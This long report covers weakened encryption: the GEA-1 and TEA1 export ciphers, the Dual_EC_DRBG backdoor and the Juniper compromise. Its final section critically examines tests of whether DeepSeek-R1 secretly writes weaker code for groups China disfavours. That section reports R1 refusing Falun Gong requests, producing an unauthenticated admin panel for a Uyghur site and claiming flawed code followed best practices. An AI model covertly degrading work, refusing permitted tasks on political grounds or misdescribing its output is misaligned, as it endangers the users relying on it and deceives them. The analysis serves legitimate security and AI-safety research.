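The first, GEA-1, protected GPRS, the service that gave many people their first mobile internet connection. According to ETSI's *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage* (1998), the cipher had to take a 64-bit key, suit at least ten years of continuous use, and be as strong as possible while remaining "generally exportable". ETSI published these criteria but kept the cipher confidential. Its evaluators concluded that GEA-1 gave adequate protection against eavesdropping.

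More than twenty years later, Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) obtained the design from an anonymous source and published the first full analysis in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*. GEA-1 uses the key to fill three internal registers. Two of them together should have close to 2⁶⁴ possible starting states but have only 2⁴⁰, so an attacker can break the cipher with about the effort a 40-bit key would take. To test whether this could be an accident, the researchers generated a million random variations on the registers, and none came close to being so weak. In *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021), a statement from CASA, the Bochum research cluster where several of the team worked, Beierle compared the odds of this happening by chance to those of getting all six numbers right in the German lottery twice in a row.

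The number 40 also suggested a link to export rules. A French decree of 1998 exempted ciphers from authorisation for use and import, though not for export, if an attacker could search all their keys in 2⁴⁰ tries. The researchers could only infer the link because ETSI had never published the limit it was designing to. An ETSI spokesperson then confirmed it, telling Vice that the institute had followed export control regulations "that limited the strength of GEA-1", as quoted in TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design*.

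ETSI produced GEA-1's successor, GEA-2, about a year later, when export rules had eased. Beierle and colleagues broke it too, with work equivalent to about 2⁴⁵ tries instead of the 2⁶⁴ implied by its key length. Both ciphers were far weaker than advertised, but they found signs of deliberate weakening only in the structure of GEA-1.

ETSI banned GEA-1 from phones in 2013, but the Bochum team still found it in current Android and iPhone models in 2021. The team thought the practical danger was small by then because most traffic had moved to newer networks and usually had a second layer of encryption.

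### TEA1: an 80-bit key cut to 32

The second cipher, TEA1, protects more sensitive traffic. It is part of TETRA, an ETSI radio standard from the 1990s that police forces, armies, railways, pipelines and electricity companies use around the world. TETRA came with four secret ciphers, all taking 80-bit keys. Manufacturers could see the designs only after signing a non-disclosure agreement. European emergency services got TEA2, and their counterparts elsewhere could get TEA3 if export authorities agreed. TEA1 was for general use, but some police and military forces outside Europe also relied on it.

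Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, extracted three of the ciphers from a Motorola radio and its software. They found that TEA1 first compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits. One consumer graphics card could try every 32-bit value in about 52 seconds. Trying every 80-bit key on the same card would take more than 400 million years. An eavesdropper only has to listen, and can also decrypt recordings made years earlier.

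ETSI replied that the findings did not "relate to any backdoors" and that export controls determined the strength of the encryption. In *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, Schneier (2023) answered that this was the very definition of a backdoor. His argument is stronger, because a weakness can comply with export rules and still be hidden from the customer.

Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, gave Zetter a franker account in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said the key was 80 bits long, but ETSI could not have exported the cipher if all 80 had added to its strength. A separate group of cryptographers, some of them government employees, had designed the cipher, and the TETRA project learned about the shortened key only when the cipher was delivered. Asked why nobody had told the users, he said the algorithms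 were private and customers had to satisfy themselves that the system was secure, though he agreed this was difficult with a secret cipher. An ETSI spokeswoman added that the manufacturers knew and could have advised their customers.

Murgatroyd also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough when the cipher was new. This is hard to believe, because Crypto Museum dates TEA1 to 1996 or 1997, and Kaufman had already written in January 1996 that a growing number of attackers could search 40-bit keys. There are 256 times as many 40-bit keys as 32-bit keys.

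People with access to the design could easily see the problem. One of TEA1's developers told Crypto Museum that the reduction was in ETSI's specification and plainly visible in the code. American diplomats seem to have known as well. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) mentions a leaked 2006 cable about the sale of Italian TETRA equipment to Iran, which put the encryption at "less than 40-bits". TEA1 is the clearest example of covert degradation among the export-grade products, because governments and manufacturers had this information while police forces that bought the radios were told in a brochure that the encryption was 80 bits.

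TEA1's weakness is difficult to fix because radios that use a stronger cipher can't communicate with those that still use TEA1. Meijer and colleagues point out that an operator would have to update or replace every device, without a secure transition period. Murgatroyd advised anyone who needed high security to add end-to-end encryption. Schneier reports in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* that Meijer and colleagues later examined one such product, built on a scheme that ETSI had endorsed, and found that it cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits.

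ETSI introduced three more TETRA ciphers in 2022 and made them public in 2024, so a customer's own cryptographers can now check them. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* (Alich, Askeland and colleagues, 2024) reports that all three take 192-bit keys. Its abstract describes one of them, TEA7, as obviously weakened, along with TEA1 and TEA4.

### Who else could get in

| Product | Advertised key | Key left to search | Time at a billion keys a second | What an attacker needed |
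|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export web browsers | 128 bits | 40 bits | 18 minutes | A fast enough computer |
| Lotus Notes, International Edition | 64 bits | 40 bits for the US government, 64 for others | 18 minutes, or 585 years | The government's private key |
| GEA-1 | 64 bits | about 40 bits | 18 minutes | The secret design and a computer |
| TEA1 | 80 bits | 32 bits | 4 seconds | The secret design and a computer |

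Of these products, only Lotus Notes had anything to stop a third party from exploiting the weakness. The governments that set the limits relied on having more computing power than anyone else, an advantage that kept shrinking. Sixteen years after the first public factorisation of a 512-bit RSA number, factoring one cost $75. Secrecy gave GEA-1 and TEA1 some protection against amateurs and criminals, but a foreign intelligence service could steal a specification or take a radio apart, as three Dutch researchers eventually did.

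A state with a large budget can sometimes gain an advantage without asking anyone to weaken encryption. Adrian and colleagues estimated that in 2015 a government could plausibly afford to break a 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman prime, a size many people still considered safe. Breaking one common prime would have allowed passive eavesdropping on 18% of popular secure websites, and breaking a second would have exposed 66% of a common type of virtual private network. They found leaked NSA documents consistent with the agency having done something like this. But this kind of advantage also expires when computers get cheaper, and the state's own companies may still be using the same primes.

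Lotus's design gave one government a more durable advantage. A rival with a faster computer still had to search all 64 bits unless it could steal the NSA's private key. The drawback for the NSA was that Kaufman had disclosed the key's existence in a paper. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number standard that the agency promoted a few years later, may also have had a secret key, but nobody disclosed its existence.

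## Dual_EC_DRBG: a random number standard that may have had a secret key

Lotus disclosed in its paper that the American government held a key to its product. The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator) may have had a similar key, but its designers never mentioned one. The NSA supplied the generator, NIST made it an American standard in 2006, and dozens of commercial products included it. Whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict all later outputs from a single one. Cryptographers widely believe that the NSA kept this number, though nobody has proved it.

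### How the generator works

A software random number generator keeps a secret number called its state. Each time a program needs random bits, the generator uses the state to calculate an output and then replaces the state with a new one. Outsiders can see some of the outputs, because many security protocols send one random number unencrypted and use the next to make a key. The generator is therefore secure only if nobody can work backward from an output to the state.

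Dual_EC_DRBG does its calculations on an elliptic curve, here the set of points (x, y) that satisfy a particular equation in whole-number arithmetic. A fixed rule for adding two points gives another point on the curve, and adding s copies of a point P together gives the point written sP. A computer can calculate sP almost instantly even when s is 256 bits long, but nobody has published a practical way to find s from P and sP.

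The standard lists two points, P and Q. From state s, the generator does the following:

1. It calculates sQ, takes the x-coordinate, drops the first 16 bits and outputs the rest.
2. It calculates sP and takes the x-coordinate as the next state.

On these curves, P = dQ for some number d. An eavesdropper who knows d and sees an output can reconstruct the point sQ and multiply it by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the result is the generator's next state, from which she can compute all its later outputs.

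Ordinary powers work the same way and are easier to follow. Replace the points with remainders after division by 23, and replace multiplying a point by s with raising a number to the power s. Let g = 5 play the part of Q and let the secret number be d = 3. Because 5³ = 125 leaves a remainder of 10, h = 10 plays the part of P. If the state is 7:

- The output is 5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves 17.
- The next state is 10⁷ = 10,000,000, which leaves 14.
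- An eavesdropper who sees 17 and knows d calculates 17³ = 4,913, which also leaves 14.

She never learns that the state was 7, but she knows that it is now 14 and that the next output will be 13, the remainder of 5¹⁴.

With numbers this small, anybody could find d by trying 5, 5² and 5³ until 10 came up. On the standard's 256-bit curve, the best published methods need about 2¹²⁸ steps, roughly as many as trying every 128-bit key. The designer can avoid this work by picking a secret number first and calculating the matching point from it.

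Dropping 16 bits from each output hardly hinders the eavesdropper, who can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and rule out about half because they don't correspond to any point on the curve. Shumow and Ferguson found in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* that this left about 32,000 candidates for the next state. In every experiment they ran, two more bytes of output were enough to identify the right one.

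### From one output to a web connection

The attack is harder on real software, because a protocol may reveal too little of an output or use the numbers in an inconvenient order. In *Dual EC* (2015), Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen describe how they and seven colleagues tested the attack on four libraries that programmers use to secure web connections. They did not know d for the standard's points, so they replaced the points with their own.

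On a cluster of 16 processors, researchers needed at most 2.4 seconds to recover the generator's state from a connection made with one version of BSAFE, a library sold by the security company RSA. A second version took up to 64 minutes. Microsoft's library took about an hour if the attacker had also recorded an earlier connection, and three hours otherwise. The fourth library, a certified version of OpenSSL, had a bug that made it fail its own self-test whenever someone switched Dual_EC_DRBG on, so probably nobody had ever used the generator in that version.

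The attacker only has to listen, as with the export-grade radio cipher TEA1, but a third party who takes the product apart cannot use the backdoor without d. Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues proved in *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* that a generator with this kind of backdoor is mathematically equivalent to a form of public-key encryption. In effect, each output is a message containing the next state, encrypted so that only the holder of d can read it. The random numbers themselves carried the information, so Dual_EC_DRBG did not need a visible addition like the 24 encrypted bits that Lotus Notes attached to its data.

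### How it became a standard

In 2003 X9, an American standards committee for the financial industry, included the NSA's generator in a draft. NIST was soon writing its own standard with nearly the same text. ISO, the international standards organization, was already far along with a draft that left out the generator, and 19 of the 24 voting countries approved that draft. The United States objected to the whole document. As Bernstein and colleagues recount, it sent a 153-page replacement containing Dual_EC_DRBG and the NSA's curve points, and in 2005 ISO published a standard that included both.

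John Kelsey, one of the two NIST authors, admitted that he did not understand elliptic curves well. In an internal draft he wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" and asked for somebody who understood the attacks to check his text. In October 2004 he asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He wrote that Q could also have been generated so that nobody knew such a key, "but NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey said ten years later that he had not seen why this mattered.

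Two researchers at Certicom, a company that specialized in elliptic curves, had discovered the possible backdoor by January 2005 but apparently did not tell the committee. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to the committee the same year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that devices already used them.

As a compromise, NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points. But the standard advised against doing this, and a product had to use the NSA's points to get the certification that federal buyers required.

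The generator had a second defect that should have disqualified it. Two groups of academics showed in the spring of 2006 that its output was slightly biased, like a loaded die. It was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives. Dropping more bits from each output would have removed the bias and closed the backdoor. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in his contribution to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, a 2014 report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, that the NSA said the fix was unnecessary and NIST accepted this. He thought the NSA might have said so because the fix would also close the backdoor.

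NIST published the standard in June 2006 and revised it in March 2007. In the 2006 version, software that mixed in fresh randomness with every request often broke the link between an output and the next state, so the backdoor would not have worked. The revision restored the link by adding one more calculation at the end of each request. NIST said this would protect earlier numbers if somebody stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have given better protection without helping an eavesdropper. NIST's choice is suspicious, though committees also choose clumsy solutions for innocent reasons.

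### The warning of 2007

Dan Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack in August 2007, in a short talk at a cryptography conference in Santa Barbara. They pointed out that the standard did not explain how Q was chosen, so users could not tell whether the designer knew the secret number. They stated on a slide that they were not claiming NIST had intentionally put in a backdoor. They suggested dropping more bits or generating a new random Q for each copy of the generator.

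Bruce Schneier advised readers of Wired that November not to use Dual_EC_DRBG under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, and left the standard unchanged. Most academic cryptographers assumed the matter was closed because they thought no sensible engineer would now pick a slow, biased generator with a possible backdoor.

They were wrong about this. NIST's list of certified products included dozens with Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST (2014) noted that most of these products offered more than one generator and might use another by default, so the list overstates how many customers depended on it. In BSAFE, however, it was the default, so programmers got the NSA's generator unless they chose a different one.

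### The leaked documents and RSA's contract

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described a programme to weaken commercial encryption, including by influencing standards. The Times wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered a weakness in a 2006 NIST standard, one that two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered in 2007. It did not name Dual_EC_DRBG, but the description fits no other standard. The Times also reported that the NSA had privately called its work on the standard "a challenge in finesse". NIST replied that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard", as quoted in *Dual EC DRBG*, an archived Wikipedia article.

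That December, *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) offered an explanation for BSAFE's odd choice of default. Two sources familiar with the contract told Reuters that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. Most of the dozen current and former employees Menn interviewed thought the company had been wrong to sign, but several said that officials had misled it by presenting the generator as an advance in security.

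RSA (2013) responded on 22 December. It categorically denied entering into a secret contract to include a generator it knew to be flawed, and said it had never signed any contract intending to weaken its products. RSA said it had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in 2004, when the NSA had "a trusted role" in strengthening encryption, and that customers had always been free to choose another generator. It said it relied on NIST to settle the question after the 2007 warning, and told customers to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG when NIST advised against it in 2013.

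The statement does not mention the $10 million. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, published a close reading that concluded RSA probably did not know about the flaw when it signed. It is harder to explain why RSA did nothing in 2007, when the possible backdoor became public. Certification was a reason to keep the generator available for customers who needed it, but NIST never recommended making it the default, and no other major supplier seems to have done so.

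*RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (ASIS, 2014) reports that Art Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, told the company's conference in February 2014 that RSA had worked with the NSA, but that this had been public for almost a decade. The NSA could still have paid RSA privately. If RSA's account is true, the NSA got its generator into the market without telling the supplier what it was for, whereas at Crypto AG it needed accomplices inside the company.

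### What is proved and what is inferred

Mathematically, d must exist, and whoever generated the points could have known it. The experiments on web connections show that d would have been useful against real products. NIST's records and Kelsey's testimony show that the NSA supplied the points and discouraged a method that would have cleared the agency of suspicion.

Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept d. No published document gives the number or describes a message the agency read with it. A designer could have generated the points from a secret number and then discarded it. In *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that absolute proof almost never turns up in such cases, because some innocent explanation can usually be made to fit.

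Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, gave the agency's best-known public defence in a 2014 talk. He said the NSA wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to adopt anything so slow and ugly. This would explain why it insisted on keeping its own points in the standard, but not why it would pay RSA to make the generator the default for everybody else. George also said that nobody had yet generated their own points and carried out the attack in real life, but Bernstein and his colleagues had posted a paper the month before in which they did so.

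Felten judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a backdoor, and that seems right. The NSA had the opportunity and a programme for this kind of work, and it turned down an easy way to prove its innocence. But this evidence is weaker than the internal histories that exposed Crypto AG, in which the agencies involved described the operation as their own.

Dual_EC_DRBG was also less selective than Crypto AG. The CIA and BND decided which Crypto AG customers got weak machines, but everyone who used Dual_EC_DRBG with the standard points got the same generator, including American companies and government agencies. If there was a backdoor, the NSA was relying entirely on being the only one with the secret key to protect its own side.

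### Juniper: the same lock with a different key

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, sold NetScreen devices, which companies and government agencies used to create virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links between offices over the internet. In October 2008, Juniper released a version of the devices' operating system, ScreenOS, that used Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own Q in place of the NSA's.

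Juniper said in 2013 that this made its products safe. It said they were also protected because Dual_EC_DRBG only supplied starting values for another, older generator, so its raw output never left the device. But a new Q protects customers only if nobody knows the matching d, and Juniper has never explained how it generated its Q. The second protection, which was meant to keep the raw output inside the device, did not work.

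*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) explains why, using code reconstructed from the released software. The two generators shared a counter. Dual_EC_DRBG left it at 32 when it finished, the value that meant the older generator had already done its work. So the older generator never ran, and the device sent out raw output from Dual_EC_DRBG.

The same release also lengthened a random number that the devices sent in the open at the start of each connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An eavesdropper needs about 26 bytes to recover the generator's state in practice, so the old length would have prevented the attack. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no security benefit from using more than 20 bytes. As far as they could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. The researchers could not determine whether the changes were a remarkable series of mistakes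 or something worse.

In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q. The only other change needed was to update the expected answer in a built-in test so that it would still pass. The swap let whoever held the d for the new point read the traffic, and shut out anyone who knew the d for Juniper's original point, if there was such a person. Juniper's official releases contained the intruder's point for more than three years, including in October 2013, when Juniper was assuring customers that it used a point of its own.

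Neither customers nor Juniper could have discovered the change by examining the random numbers, because without d, the output from the intruder's point looks the same as the output from Juniper's. Outsiders could detect the accidental Debian fault of 2006, by contrast, because keys repeated. A laboratory had certified ScreenOS on the basis of the older generator without noticing that that generator never ran. Cryptographers have also proved that some machine-learning models can contain backdoors that outside testing can't find.

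Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that an internal code review had found unauthorized code that could let a knowledgeable attacker decrypt VPN connections. It gave few details. Researchers began comparing the old and new software within hours, and five days later Green (2015), in *On the Juniper backdoor*, called what Ralf-Philipp Weinmann, Stephen Checkoway and others had found "beyond belief". The team later bought a NetScreen device, installed a point for which they knew d, and decrypted a VPN connection using only its recorded traffic.

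Juniper's first repair restored its own Q, which left the device just as vulnerable to anyone who knew the original d. The company promised to remove Dual_EC_DRBG only after the press covered the researchers' results. It declined to explain how the generator got into the product, even when Congress held a hearing.

Checkoway and colleagues did not identify the intruder. In September 2021 Bloomberg reported that people involved in Juniper's investigation had attributed the 2012 change to APT5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Bloomberg also reported that Juniper had adopted the generator because the Pentagon required it for some contracts. If both reports are right, an American company put the mechanism into its product to meet a Pentagon demand, and Chinese hackers then took it over. The attribution relies on journalists' sources and an internal document, so it is much less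 solid than the evidence about the code.

Whoever was responsible, the case is a serious problem for the idea of "nobody but us". The intruder at Juniper did not need to steal d, which is the risk people usually imagine with secret keys, because it was easier to change the constant and hold a different d. Adding a backdoor to a well-designed generator would have meant rewriting much more code, with a higher risk of being noticed. Juniper's customers included the American federal government.

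*Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes a backdoor in a specification from one in a particular product. A backdoor in a specification is harder to introduce and hide, but it affects every product that implements the specification faithfully. Juniper suffered from a combination of the two, because the specification made a backdoor possible and an intruder used that opening in Juniper's product.

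### What NIST changed

Within a week of the September 2013 reports, NIST told everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the standard for comment. It dropped the generator from a draft in April 2014 and advised federal agencies to ask their suppliers whether they relied on it. The final revision kept the three other generators (Barker, Feldman and Witte, 2015).

NIST also asked its outside advisory committee to find out what had gone wrong. The committee recruited seven experts, including Felten, the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel, and Vint Cerf of Google. The experts found NIST's staff frank and helpful. In Felten's view, NIST had believed in good faith that there was no backdoor, but had deferred to the NSA on a question it should have decided for itself. NIST had no elliptic curve specialist at the time. One staff member told the experts that NIST had asked whether it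 thought there was a backdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardize a generator that could have one.

That July, the committee therefore recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, involve outsiders more and develop standards through open competitions where appropriate. It wanted NIST to be able to judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary, though it did not propose ending NIST's consultation with the NSA, which American law requires.

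NIST (2015) reported back to the committee the following February. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) had outlined the changes to cryptographers, and most were meant to make influence visible. NIST would list NSA employees as authors of the documents they helped write. In the past, some had appeared only in the acknowledgements, and the 2006 standard did not identify the NSA as the source of Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST would also publish all formal comments with its answers and keep better records. It set out the revised process in NIST IR 7977, which it finished in 2016.

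Kelsey said that procedures might help, but that preventing a repeat would also take a change in NIST's culture, more independent expertise and a recognition that well-funded attackers target standards bodies. His view seems right, because the old process had already produced several accurate warnings about Dual_EC_DRBG and NIST had failed to act on them.

### Constants that anyone can check

One technical remedy is to let others check how the constants were chosen. The designer publishes a starting value, called a seed, and runs it through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody can practically reverse. The result determines the point Q. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and a designer who started from a secret d would have no practical way to find a seed that produced the matching point.

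The 2006 standard already contained a procedure like this for users who generated their own points. NIST did not apply it to the NSA's points, and according to Kelsey, nobody seems to have ever used it. Felten suggested that NIST could easily have held a public ceremony to generate the points. He argued that even if the NSA had been completely honest, the suspicion alone damaged a standard that NIST wanted people to adopt.

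A published seed isn't always enough. The NSA supplied the seeds for another set of NIST constants, the elliptic curves recommended for digital signatures, and NIST checked that the seeds produced the curves. But Felten pointed out that if the NSA secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds and handed over one that produced a weak curve. There is no evidence that it did. To rule this out, someone the public trusts has to choose the seed openly, so that the designer gets only one try.

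Avoiding designs in which a secret like d can exist is better still. Generators built from ordinary shared-key ciphers or hash functions are less likely to hide an exclusive backdoor, because nobody knows how to make public-key encryption from such parts alone. A popular alternative is to scramble a suspect generator's output with a hash function before using it, which would have stopped the known attack on Dual_EC_DRBG. But Dodis and colleagues proved that a designer who knows the hash function in advance can create a different backdoor that survives it. Adding a random value that the designer could not have predicted solves this problem.

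### Simon and Speck

The NSA published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, in June 2013, less than three months before the reports about Dual_EC_DRBG. It designed them for devices with little computing power, such as sensors and electronic tags. Kelsey cited them in 2015 as examples of how the NSA should now proceed, by taking its designs to conferences and standards organizations for public examination.

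The NSA took two of its ciphers, Simon and Speck, to ISO, where delegates trusted it much less than they had a decade earlier. Reuters reported in September 2017 that experts from several countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, had resisted the ciphers for three years. Some feared that the NSA was promoting them because it knew how to break them, and cited Dual_EC_DRBG as a reason for caution. The NSA offered to withdraw the weaker versions, but in 2018 the ISO group dropped both ciphers from its planned standard anyway. Another part of ISO accepted them for radio tags the same year.

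Nobody has published a backdoor in Simon or Speck, and they contain no unexplained points like P and Q. The objectors neither had nor claimed to have proof of a flaw. They wanted the NSA to justify its design choices in more detail than it was willing to give. As a result, the makers of small devices may have lost two good ciphers. But ISO had accepted a generator from the United States in 2005 without asking where its constants came from, so ISO's members had good reason not to take the NSA's word a second time.

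## DeepSeek-R1: tests of whether political words weaken its code

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published measurements suggesting that DeepSeek-R1 did worse work for people the Chinese government dislikes. CrowdStrike reported that the model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released with open weights that January, wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. This is the best-known evidence of anything like covert degradation in a widely used model. But the published numbers are weaker than the headlines suggested, and a public attempt to repeat the result failed.

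### What CrowdStrike did

In a large paired-prompt test, CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks covering ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography, and kept them fixed while changing the system prompt. The basic prompt told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Variants added a customer, a place or group, or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These additions were irrelevant to the tasks.

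The researchers ran every task five times with each of 121 prompt variants, which gives 250 responses per variant and 30,250 per model. CrowdStrike does not explain the number 121, but its list of additions accounts for it. Combining twelve general settings with nine places or groups, counting "none" as an option in each list, makes 108, and 13 named companies and charities make up the rest. If CrowdStrike counted this way, the plain prompt was one of the 121 and also had 250 responses.

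The researchers ran the full model, which has 671 billion weights, outside DeepSeek's app and online service. This ruled out any filters those services may add as a cause. A smaller model distilled from R1 showed the same pattern, often more strongly.

Another language model graded the 30,250 programs from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). This judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy when checked against a human's grades for 85 randomly chosen responses. CrowdStrike does not say which score counted as vulnerable, or whether the judge's input showed whom the code was for. The second omission matters more because a judge that graded code mentioning Tibet more harshly would create a false difference, whereas mistakes made equally for every customer would mostly blur a real one. The 85 checks, fewer than one per variant, could not have revealed such a bias.

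### How strong the Tibet result is

With the plain prompt, 19% of R1's programs had serious flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%, or eight percentage points.

The Washington Post had reported two more figures from the same research in September. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes them.

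| Whom the code was for | Flawed programs |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 19% |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% |
| An industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% |
| An industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% |

If the September and November figures come from the same experiment, nearly four of the eight points in the Tibet gap are due to mentioning an industrial control system rather than Tibet.

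CrowdStrike says that several additions produced statistically significant changes, and names Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. It does not publish its tests, so the calculation here is this report's own. With 250 programs in each group, the difference between 19% and 27.2% gives a z-score of about 2.2. If the added words had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear by chance about 3% of the time.

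That would be fairly good evidence if it were the only comparison. But CrowdStrike could compare 120 variants with the plain prompt, and about 3% of them, or three to four, should show a gap this large even if political words have no effect on R1's code. With a standard correction for this many comparisons, a variant would need about 33% flawed code to be statistically significant. Compared with the 22.8% for industrial control systems in general, Tibet's z-score is only 1.1, which is not significant even without a correction.

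Five answers to the same task are also not independent. If mentioning Tibet affects some tasks much more than others, the effective sample size is closer to 50 tasks than to 250 programs. But both groups contained the same 50 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison, which requires the full data, might detect an effect that this rough calculation misses.

The Islamic State figure still holds after the correction, assuming CrowdStrike graded the roughly 97 programs left after refusals. But the Islamic State is the one group on the list that hardly any government would defend. A model that writes worse code for it may have learned to associate the name with bad things, and it could have learned that from American newspapers as easily as from Chinese ones.

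Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had chosen its most striking results to report. He noted that CrowdStrike gave a rate for one very specific Tibetan customer but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. The Post had said only that requests for Tibet, Taiwan or Falun Gong were "somewhat more apt" to produce poor code.

CrowdStrike probably has the data to answer him. If the count of 121 above is right, Tibet appears in 12 variants, or 3,000 programs, and another 3,000 programs have the same settings but name no place or group. With samples that large, even a gap of two percentage points would be hard to explain by chance. The combined rates would be much better evidence than the single, widely quoted figure. It would also help to know whether the same words affected the Western models, for which the study gives only a remark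 about refusals and the error rates for prompts with no added words.

### The Uyghur website

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike used a longer prompt with several political triggers to ask R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community centre. The result looked finished, with a sign-up form, a welcome page and an admin panel, and it stored passwords properly. But R1 hadn't written any code to check whether a visitor had logged in, so anybcould open the admin panel. The panel showed every member's email address and location, according to *DeepSeek Has ‘Kill Switch’ to Shut Down Topics That Beijing Wants Censored* (Fu, 2025).

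This would be a dangerous flaw for a persecuted minority. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the versions, R1 protected passwords badly or not at all. When the researchers asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

The comparison is suggestive, but CrowdStrike does not say how many sites of each kind it generated or how it scored them. A fan club also differs from a Uyghur community centre in ways unrelated to Chinese politics. A community centre for another minority, with the same features and an equally long prompt, would have been a better control.

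A shorter example in the study has a similar limitation. R1 wrote secure code to handle PayPal notifications for a financial institution. When the prompt placed the institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly in the code, read users' data in an unsafe way and produced a program that was not valid PHP, yet wrote that it followed "PayPal's best practices". Since about a fifth of R1's programs are flawed anyway, it would be easy to find an opposite pair, in which the code for Tibet is secure and the other code is flawed.

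### Refusals

The evidence on refusals is much stronger. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed, and that difference is far too large to be chance. R1 refused to write code for the Islamic State 61% of the time, and Western models also refused such requests.

R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so CrowdStrike could read what came before a refusal. Sometimes R1 wrote that Falun Gong was a sensitive group and that helping might be "against policies", wrote that it would focus on the technical question, and planned the program in detail, but then refused to help. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". There was no outside filter, so the behaviour must come from the weights.

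Other researchers had already found political censorship in R1's weights. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that copies of R1 running on users' own machines refused some questions about China or gave stock positive answers. In those cases the model skipped its reasoning, unlike in the late refusals CrowdStrike saw. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 646 politically sensitive topics through DeepSeek's online service and found only 12 outright blocks. More often, the final answer left out material from the reasoning.

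The refusals show that R1 treats some customers differently for political reasons, although an open refusal is not covert degradation. They also complicate the study's main measurement. R1 refused nearly half of the Falun Gong requests, so the judge had fewer programs to grade, and the requests R1 accepted may not be typical of the rest.

### The attempt to repeat it

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, Kroiz and Singh report that they tried several versions of the experiment and did not find the effect. They were in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and had hoped to study the CrowdStrike result as a realistic example of misalignment.

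They first had a model rate the code from 1 to 5, as CrowdStrike had, and counted scores of 3 or more as vulnerable. They also tried a yes-or-no test written separately for each task. To make the trigger stronger, they invented a company that supplied water-treatment control systems and promoted Falun Gong's ideology, and in one version they linked it to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". The stronger trigger did not produce the effect either.

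Another version of the test graded the code with static analysis, which scans a program for known bad patterns without running it, instead of using a model as judge. According to *gersonkroiz's shortform*, a second copy of the post, this version used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test set from Meta and CrowdStrike. Two prominent triggers made no noticeable difference compared with a control.

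Kroiz and Singh offer their failure as a warning to others who might try, and say their own approach may have caused it. CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design, and neither Kroiz nor Singh had a background in security, which would have helped them write the judge's instructions.

In one experiment, about 85% of R1's programs counted as vulnerable even without a trigger, which was the most puzzling result. A reader first suspected the scanner or the tasks, but concluded after looking at the code that R1 really was writing insecure programs. Many of the tasks were easy to get wrong in a particular way. One asked for a web page that displays a visitor's search term, which is unsafe unless the programmer neutralises any code the visitor types in.

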